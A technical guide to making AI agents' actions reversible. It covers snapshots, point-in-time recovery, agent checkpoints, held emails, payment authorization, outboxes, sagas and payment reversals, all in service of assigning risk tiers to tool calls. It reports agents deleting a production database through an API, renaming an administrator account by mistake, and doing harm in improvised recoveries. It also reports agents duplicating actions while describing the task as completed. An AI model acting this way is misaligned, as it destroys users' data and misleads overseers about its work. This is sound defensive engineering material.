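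Developers should test two cases before relying on versioning in AWS buckets. AWS's web console can't restore a deleted folder, so recovering one takes a script or a command-line tool. AWS also gives conflicting accounts of what happens to files without their own version ID, which is normal for files uploaded before versioning was turned on. Its deletion guide says a plain delete can't permanently remove an object from a versioned bucket, but an AWS troubleshooting page says it can remove these older files. Deleting an unimportant file of this kind would show what happens in a particular bucket.

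### Snapshots and database branches

A snapshot preserves a whole disk or database as it was at one moment. Copying a 100 GB disk would take a long time, so most systems use a method called copy-on-write. The disk is divided into small blocks, and the snapshot starts as a list of the blocks in use. When a program later changes a block, the system keeps the old contents for the snapshot and stores the new contents separately. If programs change 3 GB of the disk, the snapshot takes up about 3 GB.

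A snapshot works below the level of files and tables, so restoring it can undo nearly anything an agent does to the disk, including deletions, overwrites, schema changes and changes made by shell commands. Restoring it also loses everything written since it was taken. Whether a snapshot survives the loss of the whole disk depends on where the provider keeps it. At the hosting company Railway, for example, wiping a volume (its term for a disk) also deletes the volume's backups.

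Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly backups, which are kept for 6, 27 and 89 days respectively. When a user restores one, Railway creates a new volume from the backup and attaches it in the same place as the current volume, which it detaches but keeps in the project. The user reviews the change and then restarts the service on the new volume. Anything written since the backup is still on the old volume, so someone can copy it across, and choosing the wrong backup does no permanent harm.

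Users can also take Railway backups manually, and a harness that could do this before each dangerous call would reduce the loss to almost nothing. But Railway limits manual backups to 50% of the volume's size, so they could stop working as the database grows. Under the capture rule described earlier, the dangerous calls would then return to their original tier.

A database branch is a snapshot that programs can write to. It starts by sharing all its data with the main database and takes up extra storage only for what changes. If an agent has the password for the branch but not for the main database, it can delete rows or drop tables without affecting customers. Discarding the branch undoes all the agent's changes and loses only the agent's own work.

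A branch postpones the risky step, since someone eventually has to change the main database. The company usually can't replace the main database with the branch, because the branch lacks the orders placed since the agent started. Instead, a person or program runs the tested commands again on the main database, and that run needs its own risk tier. Branches are most useful for schema changes, where the same few commands should work in both places.

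### Point-in-time recovery

A snapshot can restore data only to the moment it was taken. Point-in-time recovery can restore a database to almost any moment by combining a base copy with a log of every change made since. PostgreSQL already writes such a log to recover from crashes. To use it for point-in-time recovery, an administrator sets the server to save a copy of the log elsewhere.

PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* gives the example of someone who drops an important table at 5:15 p.m. on Tuesday and realizes it at noon on Wednesday. The administrator stops the server, sets the current data aside and puts the base copy in its place. PostgreSQL then replays the log up to 5:14 p.m. This recovers the table, but the restored database lacks any work done after that time. PostgreSQL starts a separately numbered log after each recovery, so an administrator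 who picks the wrong moment can try another.

PostgreSQL can stop recovery at a named restore point as well as at a clock time. A harness could create a restore point immediately before a dangerous call, so the administrator would not have to work out the exact second things went wrong.

The method covers deletions, overwrites and schema changes. It also covers the loss of the whole disk if the base copy and the log are on another machine, but any work since the log was last copied there is lost. PostgreSQL copies the log in pieces, normally of 16 MB, and only when each piece is full, which could take hours on a quiet database. Administrators can set a time limit that forces it to copy sooner, and about a minute is reasonable according to PostgreSQL's manual. With that limit, losing the disk means losing roughly the last minute of work. After an agent's mistake the disk is normally still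 there, so the administrator can copy the rest of the log from it and lose nothing from before the point where recovery stops.

The main drawback is that PostgreSQL can only restore everything the server manages, not one table or one customer. To recover a single row, an administrator can restore the whole system on a second machine and copy the row back. The log also takes up a lot of space on a busy system and takes longer to replay as it grows, so administrators have to make new base copies regularly. If the server can't save the log, unsaved pieces pile up on its disk. Once the disk is full, the database shuts down until someone frees space.

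### A nightly snapshot and a mistake at 17:00

Suppose an online shop receives 40 orders an hour, day and night, and snapshots its database at 02:00. At 17:00, an agent that was supposed to delete some test orders drops the whole orders table. The website stops accepting orders, and an administrator finds the cause within minutes.

Restoring the snapshot brings back the table as it was at 02:00, so the shop loses the 600 orders placed in the 15 hours since. They aren't on the old disk either, because the agent dropped the table that held them. Hourly snapshots would have limited the loss to 40 orders. With point-in-time recovery to 16:59, the shop would have lost at most one order, and with a named restore point made just before the call, none.

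The loss is much smaller if the agent deletes only a few rows. If it removes the test orders and, by mistake, five real orders from last week, the administrator can open the snapshot separately and copy those five rows back into the live table, leaving the day's 600 new orders alone. Only changes made to the five orders since 02:00 are lost. If the warehouse shipped one of them at 11:00, it will be marked as unshipped again, and the customer may get a second parcel.

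A nightly snapshot could justify a lower tier for deleting individual old orders but not for dropping the whole orders table. It might be enough for dropping a price list that changes once a month. The tier has to reflect how much the affected data changes between snapshots, not just whether a backup exists.

### Checkpoints in agent tools

Programming agents often have their own recovery system. Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and saves the files it edits, so the user can return the files, the conversation or both to an earlier prompt. It keeps saved files for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

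Checkpoints cover edits made with the agent's editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. If Claude Code rewrites notes.txt with its editing tool, rewinding restores the old text, but if it deletes the file with the command rm notes.txt, rewinding won't bring it back. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the same approach for developers who build their own agents, with checkpoints that track changes made by the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools.

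Rewinding also usually doesn't undo edits made by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. It skips linked files, whose contents may be shared with other folders, and shows a warning when it does. It normally doesn't undo changes made by people or other sessions, unless they changed files that the session being rewound also edited. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

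Kiro, AWS's programming agent, has a similar feature, but its checkpoints don't last as long. It keeps them in a hidden repository that it deletes when the session ends, so someone who finds a mistake the next morning may have no checkpoint to restore. It also doesn't track files outside the working folder.

These gaps matter because agents routinely use shell commands. A company that puts "file changes" in a low risk tier because of checkpoints has covered only some of the ways its agent can change a file. It should limit the lower tier to the tracked editing tools, or run the agent on a disk that takes a snapshot before each shell command.

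Local checkpoints don't cover remote services. Suppose an agent writes a file of commands that remove a column from a company's database, and then runs them. Rewinding deletes the file, but the column is still gone. Rewinding may even make things worse, because the restored program relies on a column that the database no longer has.

A restored agent can also repeat its mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, so the figures don't measure how often checkpoints recover damaged files.

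One example involves lasting damage. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would let it try again, but the account would keep the wrong name.

### The mechanisms compared

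The table assumes that the kept copy still exists and that someone restores the whole unit.

| Mechanism | Unit restored | Data lost | Storage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-deletion flag | One row | None from the row, but linked rows may be missing or out of date | The full row until the purge |
| Trash folder | One file, folder or project | None from the file; jobs cancelled by the deletion may not resume | The full file until the purge |
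| File version history | One file | Edits made since the restored version | Depends on the service; in Drive, "Keep Forever" versions count toward the limit |
| Versioned object storage | One object | None after a plain delete; after an overwrite, changes since the restored version | Every version in full |
| Copy-on-write snapshot | A whole disk or database | Everything written since the snapshot, up to 24 hours if it runs nightly | Only the blocks changed since the snapshot |
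| Database branch | Everything the agent changed in the branch | Only work done in the branch | Only the blocks that differ from the main database |
| Point-in-time recovery | All databases on a server | Everything after the stopping point; about a minute if the disk is destroyed | A base copy plus a log of every change |
| Agent checkpoint | Files changed with the agent's editing tools | Edits made since the chosen prompt; shell and remote changes stay in place | Copies of the edited files |

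## How do delayed sending and cancellable orders keep an action reversible?

Delayed sending and cancellable orders hold a message, payment or order for a while before it has any outside effect. Cancelling during that time prevents the effect, so nothing has to be undone. The delay matters because restoring a saved copy can't take back an email or a payment.

A hold is stronger than a later remedy such as a refund or a recall, because the remedy needs the other party's cooperation. For payments, messages and disclosures, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) calls compensation "useful but weaker than prevention", and a hold is a form of prevention.

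A hold splits one call into two, such as queueing an email and later releasing it. Queueing belongs in tier R1 because the agent or its user can remove the email before any outsider sees it. Releasing it is still R4. Queueing can safely run without approval, but whether the release can too depends on what happens during the wait.

### A held email

A mail program with an "undo send" feature holds each message until a timer runs out. If the user cancels before then, the message becomes a draft again. Otherwise the program sends it, and the sender has no reliable way to get it back.

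Most of these timers are short. Gmail lets users choose 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*), and the default is five (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). Mail on iPad gives users ten seconds, with the option of a longer delay (Apple, *Unsend email with Undo Send in Mail on iPad*). The new version of Outlook allows at most ten seconds, according to Microsoft, but the classic version can hold all outgoing mail for up to 120 minutes (UT Dallas, *Delayed Delivery for All Emails in Outlook's Desktop Version*).

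Delaying an email makes mistakes recoverable only if someone or something checks the email before it goes out. A ten-second delay is enough for a person who notices a missing attachment just after clicking send, but it doesn't help when an agent emails 200 customers at 3 a.m. and nobody is watching. An employee could read the queue each morning, a second model could compare each recipient with the customer's record, or a rule could stop any batch of more than 50 messages. If the check catches seven of ten bad emails, the other three still go out, whether the delay is an hour or a day.

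Delay can also cause harm. A two-hour hold does little harm to a newsletter, but it could be disastrous for a message telling an engineer that a hospital's computers have failed. If a company holds an order to sell shares for ten minutes, the price may fall sharply before the sale. For urgent messages, developers can limit what the agent can send instead of delaying it, for example by giving it a tool that sends only a fixed alert to the engineers on duty.

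### Deletions and changes that wait

AWS's Key Management Service stores the keys that decrypt companies' data. Deleting a key usually makes everything encrypted with it permanently unreadable, so AWS requires customers to schedule the deletion 7 to 30 days ahead, with 30 as the default. They can cancel at any time before the wait ends.

The key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion. This exposes mistakes while the company can still get the key back, because programs that still need it start to fail. The company can also set an alarm for any attempt to use the key. A queue of delayed emails doesn't reveal mistakes in this way. Cancelling the deletion restores the key, but it doesn't recover any business lost while the programs were down.

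The alarm can miss people and programs that still need the key. Some keys have a public half that people can download and use to encrypt data outside AWS, where the alarm can't detect it. They could keep encrypting files that nobody will be able to read once the key is deleted. A program that needs the key only when it restarts might also run normally throughout the wait and fail after the key is gone.

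A hold, like a trash folder, protects only against actions that go through it. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo deleting a volume in its dashboard, but volumes deleted through its API were gone immediately. An agent used the API to delete a customer's production database, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour wait to the API.

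Other changes to a Railway project wait for a command instead of a timer. According to Railway's *Staged Changes*, the service collects additions, removals and new settings in a list that shows the old and new values side by side. The user can discard any of them, and clicking "Deploy" applies the rest at once. Railway's own agent stages all its destructive operations.

If only a person can click "Deploy", staging is a form of approval. It combines many requests into one decision at the end of the task, so the person is interrupted less and can see how the changes fit together. But someone faced with forty changes may approve them without reading, just as people do with individual prompts. If the agent can deploy its own changes, staging only adds a second call before they take effect. Railway applies networking changes immediately, so staging doesn't cover them.

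### Card payments and open orders

A card payment can happen in two steps. The customer's bank first reserves the money (authorization), and the seller later collects it (capture). If the seller cancels before capture, the reservation ends and no refund is needed. According to *Review uncaptured payments* by the payment company Stripe, its dashboard has a "Cancel" button for an uncaptured payment and a "Refund" button for a completed one.

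Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* lists how long sellers have to capture the money. For most online card payments, the limit is seven days. Visa allows four days and 18 hours for online payments that the seller initiates, such as a subscription renewal. Mastercard, American Express and Discover allow two days for payments made in person. Some Japanese accounts get up to 30 days for payments in yen.

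The default outcome when nobody acts matters as much as the time limit. Under manual capture, the authorization expires and the customer keeps the money, so an agent's unnoticed mistake costs the seller at most a sale. Stripe is also testing automatic delayed capture, which by default collects the money about six hours before the authorization expires. *Place a hold for a payment*, from the payment company Mollie, describes a similar delay of up to seven days. With either automatic version, the customer is charged if nobody notices the agent's mistake.

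A seller can combine the two approaches. In one of Stripe's examples, a program immediately captures payments that the fraud system hasn't flagged and leaves the others for a person to review. Approving a payment in review doesn't capture it, so the seller needs another click or a second program to do that. A seller who forgets this step will lose good orders when the authorizations expire.

Even a cancelled authorization can affect the customer, who can't spend the money while it is reserved and may see what looks like a charge on the card statement. Afterpay, which lets shoppers pay in installments, collects the first installment at authorization and refunds it if the seller never captures the payment, so cancelling means compensating for a payment already taken. Other payment methods, including the Dutch system iDEAL, don't support separate authorization and capture.

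An agent that buys things can't use this mechanism by itself, because the seller decides when to capture the payment. The agent has to rely on cancelling the order. A shop may accept a cancellation until the warehouse ships the goods, after which the buyer has to return them. In the shopping example above, having to return the goods raised the cost of undoing an order from 3 to 12.

On a stock exchange, a limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better, and it stays open until another trader accepts. If an agent orders 1,000 shares and 600 have been bought when it cancels, the cancellation stops only the other 400. A market order trades at the best price available and usually fills at once, so there may be nothing left to cancel. With both the shop and the exchange, the agent can cancel only until an event that it doesn't control and may not foresee. A company that wants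 a predictable period for cancelling has to hold the order before placing it, and accept the risk that the price changes or the goods sell out.

### Building a hold with an outbox

Companies can build their own hold for services that don't provide one. Richardson's *Pattern* (2025) describes a common design called the transactional outbox. A program writes each message to a database table in the same transaction as the related business data, such as a new order. A separate program, the relay, reads the table and sends the messages. The database saves both the message and the data or neither, so the relay never sends a message about an order that the database failed to save.

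The relay normally sends messages as soon as it can. Adding a release time turns the outbox into a hold, as in this PostgreSQL example:

```sql
CREATE TABLE outbox (
  id         INT PRIMARY KEY,
  recipient  TEXT NOT NULL,
  body       TEXT NOT NULL,
  release_at TIMESTAMPTZ NOT NULL,
  status     TEXT NOT NULL DEFAULT 'held'
);

-- A user cancels message 7
UPDATE outbox SET status = 'cancelled'
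WHERE id = 7 AND status = 'held';

-- The relay claims message 7 before sending it
UPDATE outbox SET status = 'sending'
WHERE id = 7 AND status = 'held' AND release_at <= now();
```

The relay, not the agent, has the password for the mail service. The agent also shouldn't be able to choose or change the release time, or it could set the hold to zero. A tool that queues messages with a fixed delay prevents this.

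### When a cancellation arrives too late

A cancel request takes time to reach the relay, which may send the message first. Suppose an agent queues an email at 10:00:00 with a 30-second hold, and the user clicks "Cancel" just before the hold ends. The table compares a relay that uses the claim command above with one that reads the status and then sends the email without changing the status.

| Time | Event | Careless relay | Relay that claims first |
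|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | The agent queues the email | Status: held | Status: held |
| 10:00:29.7 | The user clicks "Cancel" | Status: held | Status: held |
| 10:00:30.0 | The relay picks up the email | Status: held | Status: sending |
| 10:00:30.1 | The cancel request reaches the database | Status: cancelled; the user sees a success message | No change; the user learns it is too late |
| 10:00:30.3 | The relay sends the email | The email goes out marked "cancelled" | The email goes out marked "sending" |

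The cancel request arrives too late with either relay, but with the careless relay, nobody knows it. The user may then send a corrected version without mentioning the first one, and the recipient gets two conflicting emails. The claim command prevents this because PostgreSQL lets only one of the two updates, the cancellation or the claim, change a held row. If the cancel request had arrived at 10:00:29.9, it would have changed the row, and the relay would have found nothing to claim.

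A crash can still leave the result unclear. If the relay stops after sending an email but before recording that it did, it may send the email again when it restarts. Richardson's solution is for receiving programs to remember message IDs and ignore repeats. That works between programs, but a customer will see both emails.

When an outside warehouse or exchange fills the order, the company can't lock that party's order record, so a cancellation may arrive too late. The company's software should show "cancellation requested" and keep the money reserved until the warehouse or exchange confirms the result. The system in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* keeps money reserved by counting uncertain effects against the agents' budget, so an agent can't spend the same money twice while a cancellation is unresolved.

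### What the agent believes during the hold

Gmail displays "Message sent" while the user can still click "Undo". A tool that gives the same response may mislead an agent. Suppose the agent queues an email with a contract for a client, reads "sent", and records in the sales database that the client has the contract. If a lawyer then cancels the email, the database is wrong, and a colleague may start pressing the client for a signature.

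In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a system that holds emails and tells the agent they are queued. The system later reports the final outcome so the agent can correct any work that wrongly assumed an email would go out.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and send a second email because the first, still held, isn't in the sent folder. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in a similar situation, using simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and publishing. In some runs, a request timed out but was still on its way. The strongest models checked whether it had taken effect, found that it hadn't, and tried again. They duplicated the action in 56% of these runs, compared with 0.5% of runs in which the first request had already gone through and only the reply was lost.

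Li also proved that checking alone can't prevent such duplicates unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. A held email has a known release time, so a tool can show the agent when it will be sent and let the agent check the queue. An idempotency key, a unique label that lets a service recognize and ignore a repeated request, is a more dependable fix. When every service accepted these keys, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. A company shouldn't rely on the agent to report the problem, since agents described the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

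### The rule for releasing output

Computer scientists worked out a rule for releasing a program's output long before AI agents existed. Programs that run for days save checkpoints so that they can restart after a crash, but restarting doesn't undo their effects on the outside world. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which can't take back money it has dispensed. If the bank's computer crashed and returned to a checkpoint from before the withdrawal, the customer would have the cash and the account would still show the old balance.

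A system must therefore make sure it can recover the state behind an output before it releases the output. The bank, for example, has to save the withdrawal before the cash machine dispenses the money. Researchers call this the output commit problem. Every output has to wait until the save has finished, and Elnozahy and colleagues treat that delay as one of the main drawbacks. Saving first also helps prevent repeated outputs, which matter because "output cannot be retracted once it is sent" (*A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems*, 2020).

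The rule protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. A bank can reliably record a payment to the wrong person and then send it. The state an agent's output is based on has to be correct as well as saved.

Mohammadi and colleagues' system uses both cancellable orders and delayed sending. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email until the bookings have succeeded and no earlier work that could conflict with them is still running. In a test with 500 valid emails and 500 that should not have gone out, it sent all of the valid ones and none of the others. A system that relied on compensation (undoing steps after they have run) sent 400 of the 500 bad emails.

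The bad emails in this test came from tasks that had failed, timed out or relied on outdated information, or that another check had rejected. If an agent writes the wrong price in a task that otherwise runs smoothly, the system will release the email unless the developer adds a check for prices. The hold also depends on correct labels. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, the system released 300 of the 500 bad emails.

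### How Cordon decides what to release

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, check the content of the whole task before releasing anything. Their system, published in June 2026, makes an agent's file changes in a temporary copy of the workspace and puts messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce each later one. The rule for committing a task is

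commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here T is the task, E is its external effects, and W and D are the files it wrote and deleted. Cₜ is the set of conditions in force at time t: what the user wants, the agent's permissions, and company policy. Cordon may commit a task only if the task meets those conditions, all its external effects are still waiting, and its file changes can still be undone. If the task fails the check, Cordon cancels the waiting effects and discards the file changes. If the task needs a person's consent, the outbox holds the specific action until someone decides.

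Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password, summarizes the log, and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable by itself. A filter that scans the message for the exact password may miss it if the agent reworded or encoded it in the summary. Cordon's record connects the message to the log, so Cordon can block the message if the channel isn't allowed to receive secrets.

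The researchers tested 45 tasks that each led to a harmful effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Simplified versions of nine existing kinds of defense stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers tested each existing defense on only five tasks, and never in combination. They also designed the tasks around the kind of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop mistakes outside its rules, such as a polite email to the wrong customer.

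With Cordon, the agent could still do ordinary work. It scored 90% and 100% on parts of two standard benchmarks, compared with 87.5% and 100% without Cordon. But people still had to review some of its actions. When reviewers approved every request, they gave 45 approvals across the 45 tasks, and the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. The approvals took up about 12 of those 31.4 seconds, and a real reviewer could easily take an hour. When reviewers rejected risky requests, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier.

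In all 15 trials, Cordon also removed every trace of a failed step's file changes, typically in about four milliseconds, and the agent could continue. Git's ordinary restore command left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking, and the agent couldn't continue in any trial. These results apply only to changes made through Cordon, which either blocks tools it doesn't support or records that they acted outside its control.

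Holding an action longer also gives conditions more time to change. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to put a new dataset into use after reading that it passed its checks. Before the agent acts, someone might add a harmless audit note, or the dataset might fail a later check. Either event changes the dataset's version number, so a rule that stops the agent whenever that number changes would block the action in both cases. Rechecking that the dataset is still approved would block the action only if the dataset had failed the later check.

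A final check can't ensure that several releases either all succeed or all fail. If a task has two emails waiting, Mohammadi and colleagues' system sends one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone. The system can retry the second and record what went out, but it can't recall the first.

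## What can still be put right once an outside party is involved?

When the hold on an email ends, the message goes to a server that belongs to someone else. The sender can delete their own copy, and some services can delete the recipient's, but neither makes the recipient forget what they have read. If a supplier reads an agent's email stating the highest price its company is willing to pay, the supplier will know that figure in the next negotiation even if the email is deleted. A backup can't help, because it restores lost data, and the company hasn't lost any.

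According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, an agent can't undo a sent message or payment alone because the result is outside its control. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any form of rollback.

Outsiders also react to what they receive. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the company withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer does not undo what the supplier did because of it, such as turning away another customer. They conclude that the only remedy is to control who can see an offer and when.

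Many outside effects are less final than a disclosure. Airlines cancel tickets, shops accept returns, and banks sometimes send money back. An agent can't force these reversals, but it can request them, and computer scientists have a standard way of organizing the requests.

### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to run database tasks that take hours or days without locking everyone else out. Their solution was to split a long task into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and pair each step except the last with a compensating step, C. They called such a task a saga. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

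```
T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁     (for some j from 0 to n−1)
```

In the first sequence, every step succeeds. In the second, the task stops after step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. The task's final step needs no compensating action because the task is over once that step succeeds.

A compensating step reverses the agent's own change rather than restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations and an agent adds one, making 81. Five other people then book, making 86, before the agent's task fails. The compensating step subtracts one, leaving 85. If it wrote back the original 80, the airline would lose track of five passengers. This risk arises because the data isn't locked, so other people can see each step's result and act on it before the task has finished.

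Garcia-Molina and Salem recognized that some steps have no good action that compensates for them. Nothing compensates for firing a missile. For a letter, they suggest sending a second letter that explains the problem, and for a check, a message telling the bank not to pay it.

Compensation can also fail. If the cancellation program has a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative program ready or having a programmer fix the fault. They admit that relying on a programmer is inelegant, but the saga blocks nobody else in the database while it waits. A hotel's deadline for free cancellation, however, can pass before the programmer fixes the bug.

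### A trip that falls through

In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent has €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost €1,600, so the agent abandons the trip. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller loses €900 even though every call worked as intended.

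The agent could have avoided this mistake by asking for both prices before booking anything, because it would have seen that the total was too high. Prices can change between the quote and the booking, but where the airline offers a provisional reservation that expires by itself, the agent can use one to hold the price.

Other failures are harder to foresee. Suppose a travel company's agent has a customer who is happy to pay €1,600. It buys the flight, books the hotel, and then charges the customer's card, which the bank declines. The saga now runs backward:

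| Completed step | Compensating step | What the company can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Book the hotel, €700 | Cancel the room | A €50 cancellation fee |
| Buy the flight, €900 | None, because the ticket is non-refundable | €900 |

The company has spent €950 on a trip that nobody will take. A flexible ticket with an €80 cancellation fee would have reduced the loss to €130. Even then, if the customer calls an hour after the cancellation with a working card, someone else may have the seat, and the next fare might be €980.

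The order of the steps makes a large difference. The agent could first reserve the €1,600 on the card, then book the hotel, then buy the flight, and then collect the money. If the card fails, the agent has booked nothing. If the flight sells out, the company can pay €50 to cancel the hotel, or the agent can look for another flight, since a saga can recover by completing the remaining steps as well as by undoing earlier ones.

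Leaving the step with no compensation as late as possible works only when there is just one. If the hotel is non-refundable as well as the flight, the agent has to buy one first, and the second purchase may fail. As with two held emails, software on the agent's side can't guarantee that both go through or neither does. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the providers would have to help. In this case, the airline and the hotel would have to support provisional bookings and confirm them at the same time.

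### Who supplies the compensating step?

The programmers of a 1987 database wrote each compensating step, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write the whole sequence in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records every call and, when retries and alternatives fail, works backward through the record to compensate for earlier calls. A tool's developer can state that cancel_flight compensates for book_flight, and the system passes along the confirmation number from the original booking. If the developer hasn't named a compensating tool, a language model looks for one.

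If the model finds no compensating tool, the system treats the original tool as having had no side effects. This default is dangerous because the calls without a compensating tool include sent emails and non-refundable tickets as well as harmless searches. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification. A company that wants to lower a call's risk tier should treat the lack of a compensating tool as a sign that the call is irreversible.

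Developers can't use MCP's standard labels to specify a compensating action, so Perera and colleagues had to add their own label. Developers may not fill it in, since Trofimov and Novikov found that 26% of 98,291 MCP tools had no standard labels.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Perera and colleagues' system succeeded in two of three runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The ordinary agents they tested failed every time. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and both models are now old, but most runs failed even though the flights were simulated, the cancel tool worked, and there were no fees.

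An agent can also compensate for something that never happened. Suppose it tries to charge a customer and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the agent refunds the customer to be safe but the charge never went through, the company has given money away. The refund tool should look up the original charge and pay only if it finds one.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes. The agent's improvised recovery did lasting harm in an estimated 24.6% of these cases. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action that had already worked. Others deleted the user's data or ordered the wrong product.

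Better software on the agent's side also has limits. Wang and colleagues compared several recovery systems from 2026 and found that all of them still depend on how the outside provider treats an effect after release.

### Getting a payment back

Published rules partly determine how a provider treats a payment. These rules differ mainly in who has to agree before the money comes back.

After a card payment, the seller can send a refund. If the seller refuses, the buyer can ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. Sanction Scanner's *FedNow and Instant Payment Fraud* contrasts this with instant payments, which have no chargeback. Chargebacks are mainly for problems such as fraud or goods that never arrived, so a buyer whose agent ordered the wrong size usually depends on the seller's returns policy.

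US companies pay many salaries and invoices through the ACH network, whose rules Nacha sets. A sender can reverse an ACH payment only for the errors listed in Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, which include a duplicate payment, the wrong recipient, the wrong amount and some date errors. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement. If an agent pays the right supplier the right amount for unwanted goods, it hasn't made a listed error. If the company reverses the payment anyway, the recipient's bank can return the reversal, and it has about 60 days to do so for a consumer's account.

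A proper reversal can also fail. The recipient's bank has no obligation to process it and may return it if the account is short of money, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). The Clearing House (2021), which operates payment networks, addressed a case in which a company had paid someone twice and its reversal was returned because the recipient's account didn't hold enough. The company could try again, but only within the same five days. A sender's bank can also ask for money back for any other reason. The recipient's bank must reply within ten banking days, but Nacha allows it to refuse.

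Instant payments are even more final. *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (eCFR, 2022), the federal regulation for the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, requires a recipient's bank to credit the recipient immediately after accepting a payment. The bank can ask for more time before accepting only if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient isn't entitled or permitted to receive the money. According to Lead Bank, FedNow and its private-sector counterpart, RTP, both carry payments of up to $10 million but don't support reversals, so the sender can only request a return.

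| Payment method | What the sender can try | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Card | A refund, or a chargeback in some disputes | The seller can refuse a refund; the banks decide a chargeback under the card network's rules |
| ACH transfer | A reversal within five banking days for listed errors, or a request for return | The recipient's bank |
| Instant payment | A request for return | The recipient's side |

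US consumers have some protection that doesn't depend on the recipient. If a consumer promptly reports an unauthorized electronic transfer, their own bank may owe them a refund even when it can't reverse the FedNow payment, according to official commentary that CustomsMobile reposts. This protection doesn't cover businesses, and it may not cover a consumer whose agent made the mistake, because the consumer gave the agent access to the account.

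### Withdrawing from a purchase

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. For goods, the period normally starts on delivery. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, while the buyer usually pays to send the goods back.

This right covers only consumers' purchases from businesses. If a company's agent orders forty wrong chairs from a wholesaler, the company has only the rights in its contract. The directive also makes exceptions for goods made to the buyer's specifications and for hotel rooms booked for particular dates, and it doesn't give this right for flights. A consumer's agent could return shoes it ordered by mistake, but it couldn't use this right to cancel either booking in the travel example.

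An order can also be partly complete. If a shop has sent four of ten chairs, the buyer may be able to cancel the other six but has to return the four that were sent. Shares bought on a stock exchange can't be returned. In the earlier example, an agent ordered 1,000 shares and had bought 600 by the time it cancelled, so the company can get rid of those 600 only by selling them. If it paid $20 each and the price is now $19.40, it loses $360 plus trading costs.

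If an agent buys $12,000 of shares by mistake, nobody can know when it places the order how much the company will lose, but the loss can't exceed the $12,000 it paid. A mistaken sale can be worse. If the agent sells 600 shares that the company doesn't own, the company has to buy them later, and there is no limit to how high the price might go. Cancelling an order before any of it fills avoids these losses.

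### Messages nobody meant to send

An agent can disclose information as a side effect of another action. For example, when an agent moves a shared file to the trash, the software may email everyone who follows the file, including a client. The user can restore the file in seconds, but the client still has the email.

Under the rule Waghmare and Sufi use, the call is restorable because the email is incidental. A classifier that counts every outside observer would label it irreversible. This disagreement helps explain why 67 of the 148 labels in Sufi's review became stricter and only six became more lenient. The two researchers say the boundary needs clearer guidance.

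Some notices about an agent's changes do harm and others don't. An email saying that someone trashed "Lunch menu" is harmless, but if the file is called "Redundancies, March", the name alone reveals sensitive information. Even a notice with a harmless file name can cause trouble if it leads a client to believe that the project is over and hire someone else. Developers should therefore check what the notice contains, who gets it and what those people might do next. They could also turn off notices for the agent's changes, but then colleagues would lose an early warning that a file has gone.

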